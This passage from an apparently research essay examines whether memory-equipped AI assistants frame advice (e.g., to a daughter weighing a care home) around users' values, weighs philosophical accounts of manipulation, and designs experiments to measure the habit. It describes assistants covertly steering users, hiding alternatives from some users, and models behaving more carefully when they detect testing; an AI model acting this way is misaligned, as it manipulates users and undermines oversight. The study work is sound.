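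Instructions to the model can make finer distinctions. Telling five models to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced the failures, but the models also used fewer of the helpful memories. An automated search for better wording produced a more balanced prompt, which told the model to judge each memory's relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as established fact. That prompt would discourage some changes in the content of advice, but an assistant could follow it and still change the frame, for example by telling the daughter that finding round-the-clock care is what she owes her father.

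Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model used them. With GPT-4o-mini, the strongest improved scores on their benchmark by up to 20% but reduced the assistant's ability to recall and use information about the user by up to 8.5%. Gentler methods preserved that ability but improved scores by at most 6.7%. No method brought a model with memory close to its performance without memory.

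A company can also avoid storing certain values, as Anthropic does by default with religious beliefs and politics. This removes the most obvious cue without requiring a decision each time about what is relevant. But a religious user who wants advice grounded in her faith then has to mention it in each new chat or change a setting. It is unclear how well this works, because a model might still infer her faith from other details, such as a regular commitment on Sunday mornings.

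Jain and colleagues suggest showing users which memories shaped an answer and letting them turn personalization down. They did not test either idea. ChatGPT already does part of this by listing sources, but the list may be incomplete. Still, if the daughter saw a church reading listed under an answer about care homes, she could at least ask for the same advice without it.

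## Where does tailoring end and manipulation begin?

Tailoring advice to someone's values becomes manipulation, roughly, when the framing only makes the advice easier to accept and no longer gives the person a reason to follow it. Philosophers disagree about details such as whether manipulation has to be hidden or intentional. We can't settle the question with any of the four links, because evidence that assistants have learned to match users' values wouldn't show whether they should stop. An assistant that tells the daughter she owes her father round-the-clock care could, with the same words, be helping her see her situation clearly or using her guilt to persuade her.

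### Four accounts of manipulation

Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives no definition that they all accept. Four accounts are especially useful for judging moral frames.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This separates it from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. The daughter can see the frame in the words "as God commands", but she can't see why the assistant chose it. It may have chosen it because a memory profile mentions her church, or because people like her rated similar answers highly.

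Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can also be quite open. In one example, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, although his tactic is obvious. In another, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She fully understands the targeting, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the target noticed it. Whether someone had been manipulated would then depend on how alert they were, and the obvious remedy would be to educate users instead of changing what companies do.

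Robert Noggle's 1996 account covers the guilt trip better. According to Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. An assistant would manipulate the daughter in this sense if it made her feel guiltier than her situation warrants. The account fits nagging and peer pressure less well, because they needn't give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. Noggle has since extended it to cover them by treating a choice against one's own better judgment as another kind of mistake.

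The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this standard, "God commands it" is more manipulative than "this could be a way to honour him", because it leaves the daughter less to think about. But it is hard to say how much reflection is sufficient. Klenk objects that people often have good reasons for unreflective thoughts and feelings. For example, a woman can have good reason to look after her father without first calculating whether she should.

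On Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows them any reasons they have to do so. A car salesman who appeals to a customer's pride only because pride sells cars is manipulating the customer, even if he believes the customer needs the car. Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and suspects that parents often manipulate their young children permissibly. So even if an assistant's answer is manipulative on this account, it may not have been wrong to give it.

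### When nobody means to manipulate

These accounts mostly describe people with aims, whereas an assistant may simply have a habit. In an attempt to characterize manipulation by AI systems without assuming that their designers want it, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, proposed four things to look for:

- incentive: influencing people in a certain way increases the system's reward in training;
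- intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective;
- covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences;
- harm: on one definition they discuss, a person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

A researcher can find a system's incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path leads from the system's action, through someone's beliefs or feelings, to its reward, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs or feelings. In training on thumbs-up ratings, one such path runs from the wording of an answer, through the daughter's feelings about it, to her rating. Her decision about her father isn't on that path, so such training could in principle teach an assistant to manipulate people's approval without manipulating their decisions. However,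 a frame she likes may also affect her decision.

Carroll and colleagues consider intent separately from incentives, because a system may not act on an incentive it has. One approach they describe is to ask whether a system would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. For an approval-trained assistant, the answer may differ between the training process and the finished assistant. If believers began to dislike hearing about God from a chatbot, further training would make such answers rarer, so the training process adapts. The finished assistant might keep mentioning God to a user who visibly disliked it, which would suggest a fixed habit. If it instead tried appealing to duty, then to country, until the user was pleased, that would look much more like intent. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for their systems in either case.

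They consider covertness a likely requirement for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't accept it. Coercion seems the wrong word for the trip to New York, since the daughter could still have gone. Harm is difficult in another way, because it requires a comparison. The assistant's advice could leave the daughter worse off than a wise friend's advice would have, but better off than no advice at all.

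The four philosophical accounts therefore treat a habit without intention quite differently:

| Account | Could a mere habit be manipulative? | What would decide the daughter's case |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Possibly | Whether it matters that she doesn't know why the assistant chose the frame |
| Falling short of ideals | Only if the ideals are objective | Whether her beliefs, guilt and attention suit her situation |
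| Too little reflection | Yes | How far the answer invites her to think |
| Careless influence | Only if the assistant or the company has an aim | Whether anything in the choice of frame depended on her reasons |

The account in the second row is hard to apply to a language model because Noggle's 1996 version depends on the manipulator's own view of what someone should believe or feel, and a model may have no view about how guilty a daughter should feel. Some other philosophers use objective standards, which avoid this problem but require somebody to say how much guilt is appropriate.

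On Klenk's account, it also matters whether a machine can care about reasons. Klenk suggested in 2021 that most AI systems couldn't even grasp causes, let alone reasons, and so might be unable in principle to influence anyone without manipulating them. That argument is weaker now, because current assistants can explain in detail why a consideration counts for or against a decision. But an assistant that can explain reasons doesn't necessarily choose its words to reveal them.

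How an assistant learned to match users' values also matters. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can learn manipulation by imitating it in text, as well as by being rewarded for it. Imitation could equally teach a model the habits of a good priest or a tactful nurse, who mention faith because it helps a particular person think. If value-matching comes mainly from such text, the words may originally have been chosen for good reasons, but if training favored them because people liked them, there is less reason to trust them.

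### Every answer has some frame

Defenders of tailoring can point out that all advice is framed. A surgeon must give an operation's 90% survival rate, its 10% fatality rate, or both in some order, and some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear about survival. An answer that mentions only the father's safety and the daughter's sleep is also framed, since it implies that these are what count.

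Plain advice isn't neutral, but that doesn't justify every deliberate choice of frame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but if he uses this as an opportunity to push a rival candidate out of the door, he can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

A better argument for tailoring is that a person's own values are often the reasons that matter to her. Suppose the daughter explains that she promised her mother she would look after him, then asks whether she may put him in a home. She is asking whether the move would break her promise, so a good adviser would have to discuss that. An answer about sleep and safety wouldn't address her question.

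Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) draw a distinction in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that strengthens this argument. Someone can accept moral advice because she trusts the adviser or because she has judged the adviser's reasons for herself. They argue that the second way is much better for her, because it develops her moral understanding and doesn't depend on whether a language model cares about the truth. The daughter knows what she promised and what her church teaches, so she is well placed to judge a reason based on either. She is much less able to check what the assistant says about dementia.

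The main objection is that a frame chosen because it wins approval may not track any reason. Suppose an assistant tells two churchgoing women that moving their fathers into care is what God asks. One woman's church regards arranging good care as a way to honor a parent, while the other's teaches that children should nurse their parents at home. If both women are comforted and press thumbs-up, training rewards the sentence equally, although it accurately describes only the first woman's faith. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", but the second woman can receive a bad reason that feels like a good one even if nobody intended it.

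However, users' approval can depend partly on the reasons an assistant gives. The second woman may notice that the assistant has misunderstood her church and press thumbs-down. Feinberg and Willer's military spending experiment also suggested that people respond to more than hearing their own values invoked. But users are likely to overlook mistakes they welcome, such as telling a tired woman that God is on her side when her priest would disagree. They also usually rate advice before they know how the decision turned out.

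A frame can contain a good reason even if its origin is bad, and a sentence that wins approval can also be true. But high ratings can't show that a frame matching the user's values is legitimate, so someone has to check whether the reason is good.

### Why some people refuse to reframe

Human advocates face the same choice between arguments that work and arguments they believe. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals concerned about the environment to imagine opening a workshop for conservatives. They could choose a message in liberal terms or a similar one that appealed to conservative values, including national pride. About 73% picked the conservative message. Most people may fail to reframe their arguments because it doesn't occur to them.

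Participants then rated possible reasons for their choice on seven-point scales. The odds that they had chosen the liberal message were 1.53 times as high with each extra point for staying true to their own beliefs and values, and 0.61 times as high with each extra point for persuasiveness. People gave these reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying the choice instead of reporting what led to it.

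Even those who picked the conservative message felt slightly less positive about using it than about using the alternative (3.09 versus 3.27 on a five-point scale that included feeling sincere). But few were seriously troubled, as feelings such as dishonesty and self-disgust never averaged more than 1.32 on a scale that starts at 1.

In the written comments, one person who chose the conservative message explained that not being a conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either". Another who chose it wrote that conservatives have no compassion and care only about what they can get out of the environment. A third refused to choose it, saying that it might work better in some communities but felt "too disingenuous". The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for honest persuasion in a democracy that rule out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept.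 The first participant would meet these conditions and the second might not, even though both chose the same message for the same audience.

A strict rule of this kind would be awkward for assistants, because one with no faith of its own could never mention God's commandments, even to a woman who had asked what they require. But an assistant can describe what follows from her belief without asserting the belief. It has no authority to tell her "God commands it", but whatever it believes, it can sincerely say "If honouring your father means making sure he is safe, this would do it", and she can reject the first half.

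The study is limited as evidence about real conduct because participants only said what they would do, and the messages differed in more than their values. The liberal message criticized "greedy corporations", and many who rejected it said this phrase would antagonize conservatives. Still, about a quarter of participants rejected the reframed message, often because they wanted to be true to themselves. Approval ratings don't supply that restraint, so a developer who wants it in an assistant would need to add it another way.

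### Five places to draw the line

No single account covers every case, but together they suggest five questions to ask about a particular answer.

The most important question is whether the value bears on the decision and supports the recommendation, because only then does the frame state a reason. Family duty clearly bears on how to care for a father. Faith may or may not, depending on what the daughter believes, and one church reading in an assistant's memory doesn't settle that. The value supported the recommendation for only one of the two churchgoing women. This question is also the hardest for an outsider to answer, since a clever writer can connect duty or liberty with almost anything.

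A second possible way to draw the line is to ask whether users with different values would get the same recommendation. If they wouldn't, the assistant may be telling people what they want to hear. A difference needs explaining, but it isn't wrong in itself. A woman who promised to keep her father at home, and would never forgive herself for breaking that promise, has a reason to keep him there that another woman lacks. Identical recommendations don't rule out manipulation either, since a car salesman might sell everyone the same car by appealing to one customer's pride and another's thrift.

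The third question is whether the answer leaves out drawbacks or alternatives. Carroll and colleagues note that someone who wants to keep a friend from flying can do it by mentioning recent plane crashes, without saying anything false. Omissions are a clearer sign of manipulation than moral language, because the daughter can't weigh an option she has never heard of. No answer can mention everything, so it helps to compare the answer with what the assistant tells other people in the same situation.

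Another test is whether the user would still accept the framing if the assistant explained why it chose it. Suppose the assistant added, "I brought up your faith because my notes say you go to church, and people like you tend to prefer answers that mention God." If the daughter would then feel that the assistant had been handling her, the framing fails the test. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward a hidden objective, applies this idea to a computer interface. It uses changes in people's beliefs to examine whether disclosing manipulative tactics during a conversation counteracts them.

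But the marketer who saw the baby advertisements knew everything and still wavered, so an influence can still work after it is disclosed, and still be manipulative. A better test is whether the daughter would still think the reason was a good one after learning why the assistant gave it. Researchers would have to word the question carefully because, as Carroll and colleagues warn, asking someone whether a system influenced her can prompt her to say yes.

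The last question is whether the frame stops users from weighing their options. Sunstein raises this concern, which is particularly serious for sacred values because moral messages seem to make people slightly less willing to compromise. But some people have already decided for themselves. If the daughter says she won't break her promise under any circumstances, an assistant can respect that without shutting down her thinking, as it would if it turned a value she was still considering into an order.

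Users may not examine an assistant's moral reasons closely. In their third experiment, Landes and colleagues gave people advice, apparently from a language model, on everyday moral dilemmas. The advice came with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, and absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. In another experiment, people were about equally persuaded whether the model had given them good or poor advice earlier.

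So people seem to check that advice isn't ridiculous, then often follow it. But the dilemmas were between selfish and generous choices, and people may scrutinize claims about their own religion more closely. If they don't, adding a sentence about duty may do little to persuade the daughter, but she may not notice if it is subtly wrong.

### Four answers to the daughter

The five questions give different results for the following answers, all of which recommend the move.

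- Open duty: The daughter has said that she feels she owes her father care. The assistant replies, "I'd move him. He needs someone awake at night, and finding that person is part of what you owe him. A night carer at home would do it too, if you can afford one and don't mind a stranger in the house."
- Remembered faith: She has asked a purely practical question, but the assistant remembers her church reading, which was really a favor for a friend. It replies, "I'd move him. A night carer would also work, but God commands us to honour our parents, and that isn't something to bargain over."
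- Missing carer: She has again spoken of duty. The assistant replies, "I'd move him. He needs someone awake at night, you can't be that person, and finding one is what a daughter owes her father." Women who stress their independence get the same recommendation, but they also hear about night carers.
- Lucky faith: She has said that she is praying about the decision. The assistant replies, "I'd move him. He needs someone awake at night, and finding that care is a way to honour him, as your faith asks. A night carer would do the same, so compare the two." Her church does in fact teach this. But the assistant learned the wording only because believers rate it highly, and it would have said the same if her church taught the opposite.

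| Answer | Does the value bear on the decision? | Same recommendation for others? | Alternatives included? | Would it survive disclosure? | Room to weigh? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembered faith | Not for her | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Missing carer | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only between the options she knows |
| Lucky faith | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

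The open duty answer seems fine because it uses a reason she raised herself and gives her what she needs to disagree. It could still count as manipulation only on Klenk's account, if the assistant had picked the wording without regard to her reasons, which nobody could tell from reading the answer.

The answer based on remembered faith is the crudest of the four but perhaps not the most dangerous. The daughter isn't religious, so she will probably find it strange and ignore it. By Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, an attempt that she sees through isn't manipulation. Klenk's account is more plausible here, since it judges the assistant's conduct whether or not the attempt succeeds. The same words could seriously harm a believer who was still unsure what her faith required.

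The answer that omits the carer is more worrying because it looks so reasonable. Its wording would be unobjectionable if every user heard the same thing. It wrongs the daughter because other users hear something different and she can't see that. It fails Noggle's standard because it gives her a false picture of her options, and she couldn't discover the problem however carefully she reflected. The hidden-influence account is most convincing in this case.

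The accounts disagree about the hard case, the lucky answer. There is little to object to on Noggle's account, because the daughter ends up with a true belief about her church and a fitting sense of duty. The answer is also acceptable on Sunstein's account, because it invites her to compare two options. Whether the influence is hidden depends on whether she needs to know how the assistant arrived at its wording. By Klenk's standard, the answer is manipulative if either the assistant or the company sought her approval, because the choice of frame didn't depend on whether it revealed a reason.

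Klenk's distinction between acting manipulatively and being manipulated can reconcile these verdicts. The assistant may have acted carelessly even though the daughter received a sound reason and lost nothing. That seems the right view of the case. The answer is acceptable, but a company shouldn't rely on the habit behind it, because the next believer may belong to a different church. To tell whether the assistant was careful or lucky, a test needs to compare its answers across users whose values favor different choices.

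### What developers and the law rule out

Developers' published rules prohibit manipulation but leave much of the boundary between tailoring and manipulation undefined. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's framework for how it wants its models to behave. In the October 27 version, OpenAI (2025) says it won't allow its models "to be used for targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy.

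Value-matching from memory would certainly be targeted and large-scale, because it would fit each answer to one user and reach many users. But the commitment concerns what people use the models for, and behavior that nobody asked for isn't obviously a use. The commitment also doesn't specify when adapting to someone's values becomes manipulation, so it can't settle the four cases.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closer to the five questions. It tells Claude to appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which resembles the question of whether a value bears on the decision. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. That would count against the remembered-faith answer, and also against the missing carer if Claude had access to what it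 told other users. But an assistant can't easily apply the disclosure rule to a habit it hasn't detected, and a model that answers one person at a time has no access to what it told the others.

European law sets a much higher threshold. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only when those techniques aim to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A sentence about what a daughter owes her father would rarely meet all of these conditions.

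The word "purposefully" is especially hard to apply to a learned habit. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, proposes that a system can act purposefully without thinking as a human does. Its test of intent, which Carroll and colleagues also use, would exclude manipulation that happens by chance and include a systematic pattern meant to bring about an outcome. Value-matching learned from approval would fit neither category neatly, because it would be systematic but might involve no planning.

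Such a law would leave much untouched, as the daughter's case shows. She was not offered the option of hiring a carer, which other women were given. To bring her case under Article 5, someone would have to show that the assistant's technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive, that she would otherwise have hired the carer, and that moving her father was likely to do significant harm.

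## How can the habit be measured, with and without memory?

Researchers could measure the habit by asking an assistant the same advice questions many times, changing only what it knows about the user, and counting how often its answers appeal to the user's values. Putting the value in the question, in a memory profile or in an old conversation would show what difference memory makes. Testing models saved at different stages of training would show when the habit appears, but showing that approval caused it would require training runs that differ only in the feedback. No known study has done all of this. The experiment proposed here combines parts of published designs, mostly from research on sycophancy. It covers three of the four links, and a separate study of users covers the other, raters' preferences.

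### Ten versions of every question

Suppose researchers write a few hundred questions about personal decisions, such as "My father has dementia and keeps walking out at night. Should I move him into a care home?" To measure appeals to faith, they would ask each question with one of four kinds of information about the user:

- no value cue: the question alone;
- a matching value: "I pray about this every night";
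- a different value: "I've always believed people should run their own lives";
- an irrelevant personal detail: "I swim most mornings".

Each of the three details could appear in the question, in a memory profile or in a past conversation, which makes nine versions. A tenth version has none of the details. The rest of the wording stays the same. To measure appeals to independence, the researchers would swap the roles of the two values.

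The different value is needed because an assistant might moralize more with anyone who mentions a value. If people who stress their independence also hear more about God, the assistant isn't matching its advice to their values. The irrelevant detail shows how personal information affects advice in general. For past conversations, the irrelevant version should be as long as the others, because in earlier experiments even impersonal conversations sometimes changed how agreeable models were.

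Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They ran 48,000 simulated conversations with four models about 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against. The user favored the action, opposed it or gave no opinion, and in some conditions also talked about the weather. Talk about the weather had no effect, but the models shifted toward the user's view by up to 6.5% on average.

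Some of the irrelevant details should contain a religious word without expressing a belief, such as "The care home is opposite St Mary's church". An assistant might bring up God only because the word "church" appeared, without inferring anything about the user. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, merely mentioning an answer option had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying it was correct.

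Another pair of cues could test whether it matters that the value is sacred. One user might write "I go to church most Sundays" and another "I wouldn't go against my faith for any amount of money". If both get the same answers, the assistant is adapting to religion in general.

The researchers also need to check that readers understand the cues as intended. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two language models check whether each of 210 SycoDrift messages contained the kind of pressure it was meant to, such as flattery or hostility. Both models detected it in 75.7% of the messages, but agreed that it was the main kind in only 23.3%. A sentence about prayer could also convey worry or loneliness, so a few dozen people should first read each cue and say what they think the user values.

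### Separate scores for frame and content

The main measure is the congruence score. For a value v, it is

congruence score = share of answers that use v when the user holds v − share that use v when there is no cue

If 5% of answers to the bare question appeal to faith, and 33% do when the user mentions praying, the congruence score for faith is 28 points. The bare question is a safer baseline than a second daughter with different values, because the gap between the answers the two daughters get would also grow if the assistant avoided religion with the one who stressed her independence.

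Two other measures are differences between congruence scores:

training effect = score after preference training − score just before it

memory effect = score with the cue in a memory profile − score with the cue in the question

If the score was 14 points after supervised fine-tuning and 28 after preference training, the training effect is 14 points. If it falls from 28 to 20 when the sentence about prayer moves from the question to the profile, the memory effect is −8 points, meaning the assistant uses a remembered value less readily than one the user has just mentioned. But at a score of 20, the assistant still draws on memory to bring faith into many answers to questions that don't mention it.

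Percentage points can mislead when a frame is rare. Rises from 1% to 6% and from 30% to 35% are both five points, but the odds of the frame grow more than sixfold in the first case and by about a quarter in the second. Since base models and finished assistants may start from very different rates, researchers should also report changes in the odds.

The congruence score doesn't measure what the assistant recommends, so content needs separate scores. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) offers a simple method for scoring recommendations. A language model reads a dilemma, the advice and a possible action, then answers "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" to whether the advice favors the action. Two of the paper's authors checked 100 answers by hand.

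To score facts and omissions, someone who knows the subject should write a checklist before the experiment. For the care home question, it might include the fees, the distress that moving can cause a person with dementia, and the option of a night carer. Judges would then record which items each answer mentions and which facts it gets wrong. A content shift is a change in any of these scores when the user's value changes.

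These invented figures show why one score can't replace the other:

| Assistant and user | Appeals to faith | Recommends the move | Mentions a night carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, no cue | 6% | 70% | 64% |
| Assistant A, user who prays | 48% | 70% | 64% |
| Assistant B, no cue | 6% | 70% | 64% |
| Assistant B, user who prays | 6% | 45% | 30% |

Assistant A has a congruence score of 42 points and no content shift. Assistant B has a congruence score of zero, but it steers religious users away from the care home and often doesn't tell them about the carer. A study that looked only for religious language would flag A and pass B, although B probably does more harm.

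Overall rates can also hide changes that cancel out. If mentioning prayer turned ten recommendations from yes to no and ten others from no to yes, the percentage recommending the move would stay the same. Researchers should therefore also count how many questions get a different recommendation, and compare that number with how many change for trivial reasons. The comparison is needed because the second number can be large. When Tennant and colleagues reversed the order of the reasons for and against an action, 13% to 22% of the models' judgments changed.

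### How many answers are enough?

Suppose an appeal to faith occurs in about 30% of answers and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 35%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The number of answers needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and δ is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Here n is 7.84 · (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.05², or about 1,370 answers per group. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software for this calculation.

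That is enough to measure one congruence score. Measuring a training effect of five points requires about twice as many answers per group, or about 2,700, because it combines four uncertain rates (with and without the cue, before and after preference training) instead of two. For one value and one family of models, ten versions of the questions at three stages of training would require 81,000 answers. That is a lot, but Tennant and colleagues ran 48,000 whole conversations.

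Pairing reduces these numbers. Some questions attract religious language whoever asks them, such as how to plan a funeral, and others almost never do, such as which mortgage to choose. If every version uses the same questions, the researchers can calculate the difference for each question separately, which removes much of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions:

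n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here ω² is how much the true difference varies from question to question, σ₁² and σ₂² are how much answers to the same question vary by chance within the first and second versions, and K is how many times the model answers each version.

Suppose each version has a total variance of about 0.22, of which 0.10 comes from differences between questions and 0.12 from chance. If the questions' rates in the two versions correlate at 0.8, ω² is 0.04. With one answer per question in each version, the researchers need about 880 questions instead of 1,370. With five answers per question, they need only about 280 questions, but the total rises to 1,400 answers per version. Repeating questions is worthwhile if writing good ones is harder than generating answers, which it usually is.

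Twenty rewordings of the care home question give less information than twenty different dilemmas, because they will tend to get similar answers. Miller found that accounting for such groups of related questions can make the standard error, the usual measure of a result's uncertainty, more than three times as large. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as discarding eight ninths of the data.

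Miller advises against reducing chance variation by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behavior under study. An assistant that normally appeals to faith in 40% of its answers to a question might never do so at the lowest temperature. Tennant and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which suits a test of consistency better than an estimate of how often users would see a moral frame.

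The 30 combinations of version and training stage form 435 possible pairs, and some will differ by chance. When Chandrahas reanalyzed a published ranking of nine models and corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were no longer statistically significant. The researchers should choose a few main comparisons in advance, such as the training effect for faith. They could then analyze the rest together with a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends this kind of analysis for comparing more than two language models.

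### Who decides whether an answer appeals to duty?

The easiest method is to have software count words from a moral dictionary. *Less Is Moral* (2026) notes that this method can process large amounts of text but often misses context and implicit appeals. For example, a count of the word "duty" would miss "what a daughter owes her father" but include "the nurse on duty". *MFTCXplain* (2025) adds that the link between people's explicitly moral words and their actual moral concerns is inconsistent across moral foundations. Small models trained to detect moral language handle context better but often do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, which may include chatbot advice.

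A large language model is probably the best judge, but its measured accuracy depends on how researchers define the right answer. People often disagree about whether a text expresses a moral value. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) counted a value as present if even one annotator had marked it. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the Reddit comments that expressed sanctity. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), by the same researchers, estimated how reliable each annotator was and weighted the labels accordingly. Under this method, the same model missed only 7.9% of the sanctity comments in the same collection. The way the human labels were combined probably explains most of that difference.

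Even by the more favorable standard, the language models had an average false negative rate of 19.4%, so they missed about a fifth of the moral content. Their false positive rate, the share of texts lacking a value that they labeled as containing it, was 16.1%. In one case, Claude detected all five moral foundations, including sanctity, in an angry comment about a therapist who was friends with a man's wife.

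Errors of this size would make the habit look weaker than it is. If the true rates of appeals to faith were 30% and 35%, a judge with these error rates would flag about 35.5% and 38.7% of answers. The five-point difference would shrink to 3.2 points, and detecting it would take about 3,500 unpaired answers per group instead of 1,370.

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them:

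true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to make such corrections and calculate confidence intervals for them, using a sample of human-labeled answers. The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost precision.

A judge's errors may also differ from model to model, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. Suppose the true congruence score is 20 points both before and after preference training. If the judge misses 40% of the appeals to faith in the earlier model's clumsier prose but only 20% in the later model's, and its false positive rate is 10% for both, the measured scores will be 10 and 14 points. The apparent four-point training effect would come entirely from the judge's errors. The researchers therefore need a separate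 human-labeled sample for each stage of training.

It should help to ask a judge whether the answer gives a particular value as a reason for what the user should do. Asking more broadly which moral values a text contains invites the judge to find some everywhere. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, used four labels that would work here: the text doesn't express the value, opposes it, endorses it weakly or endorses it strongly. Opposing a value needs a separate label from not mentioning it, because "You don't owe your father this" refers to family duty without appealing to it. The researchers later merged the weak and strong labels because people's judgments of strength are subjective.

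Judges should not know which version of the question produced an answer, since a judge who knows that the user prays may read religion into a neutral phrase. Hiding the question isn't always enough, because an answer may begin "Since you've been praying about this". To measure this effect, the researchers could show judges the same answer with different made-up descriptions of the user. If the labels change with the description, the judges are reacting to the user. Judges should also come from outside the group of models being tested, because language models may favor their own writing.

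The people who check the judge need training too. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators, whose experience on the project ranged from a few months to more than two years, labeled 150 texts as moralizing or not. The experts agreed with each other most, and familiarity with the project led people to recognize more cases. For sacred values, including annotators from the traditions concerned would also help. A Hindu annotator may recognize a reference to a stage of life that others take for ordinary advice about growing older.

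Checklists for content are easier to judge, but they also need testing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested their grader on 99 difficult cases that five experts had labeled and that the grader had not been given as examples. It matched the experts on 92.9% of them.

### Testing base models fairly

A base model might continue the daughter's question with another question, or with a story about her father. Researchers have to write a prompt that gets it to answer, and the wording can affect the answer's moral language. If they present the question as a letter to a church magazine, the model will mention God for reasons that have nothing to do with the user.

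In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave base models a plain question-and-answer prompt and filtered out incoherent responses. Yao and colleagues ran every model with both a plain prompt and a chat format to check whether the format caused the results. Both precautions make sense here. Researchers measuring this habit should use several neutral formats, apply the same filter at every stage and report how many answers it removed. If the prompt includes sample answers, they must not be matched to anyone's values, or they would teach the model the habit under study.

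Open models also allow a test that doesn't depend on the base model writing a usable answer. The researchers could calculate how likely the model is to write each of two fixed answers to the care home question, one plain and one that mentions God, and then measure how much the sentence about prayer changes the relative odds. This adapts Yao and colleagues' method for measuring how strongly a suggestion influences a model. The test needs no judge, but it relies on answers the researchers wrote, which the model might never produce.

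### Real users and suspicious models

Scripted users make comparisons easier to control, but real people reveal their values gradually and inconsistently. A second version of the experiment should use real conversation histories, as *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* did. Its participants could delete any exchange they didn't want to share, and only six of the 38 deleted anything, 14 messages in all. People who discuss their faith or family troubles would need at least the same protection.

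Real histories make it harder to create a version without the cue. Researchers could replace every passage that reveals the user's religion with neutral text of the same length. Each user would then serve as their own comparison, but the researchers would have to check that no remaining details revealed the religion.

Some users will reveal their values only when they object to the advice, so the experiment should include follow-up messages that object by appealing to a value. The researchers should score the first and second answers separately, for both frame and content. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh similarly compared how closely two people's expressed values matched at the start and end of an online debate.

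Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave more carefully. A care home question followed by an isolated sentence about prayer could look artificial. The researchers could ask the models to guess whether each prompt came from a real user, then check whether the congruence score is lower for prompts the models label artificial. A better safeguard is to compare the scores with those from edited real conversations. If an assistant shows no matching in scripted tests but a lot in real conversations, the scripted tests can't be trusted to show that the habit is absent.

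### Training runs that differ only in the feedback

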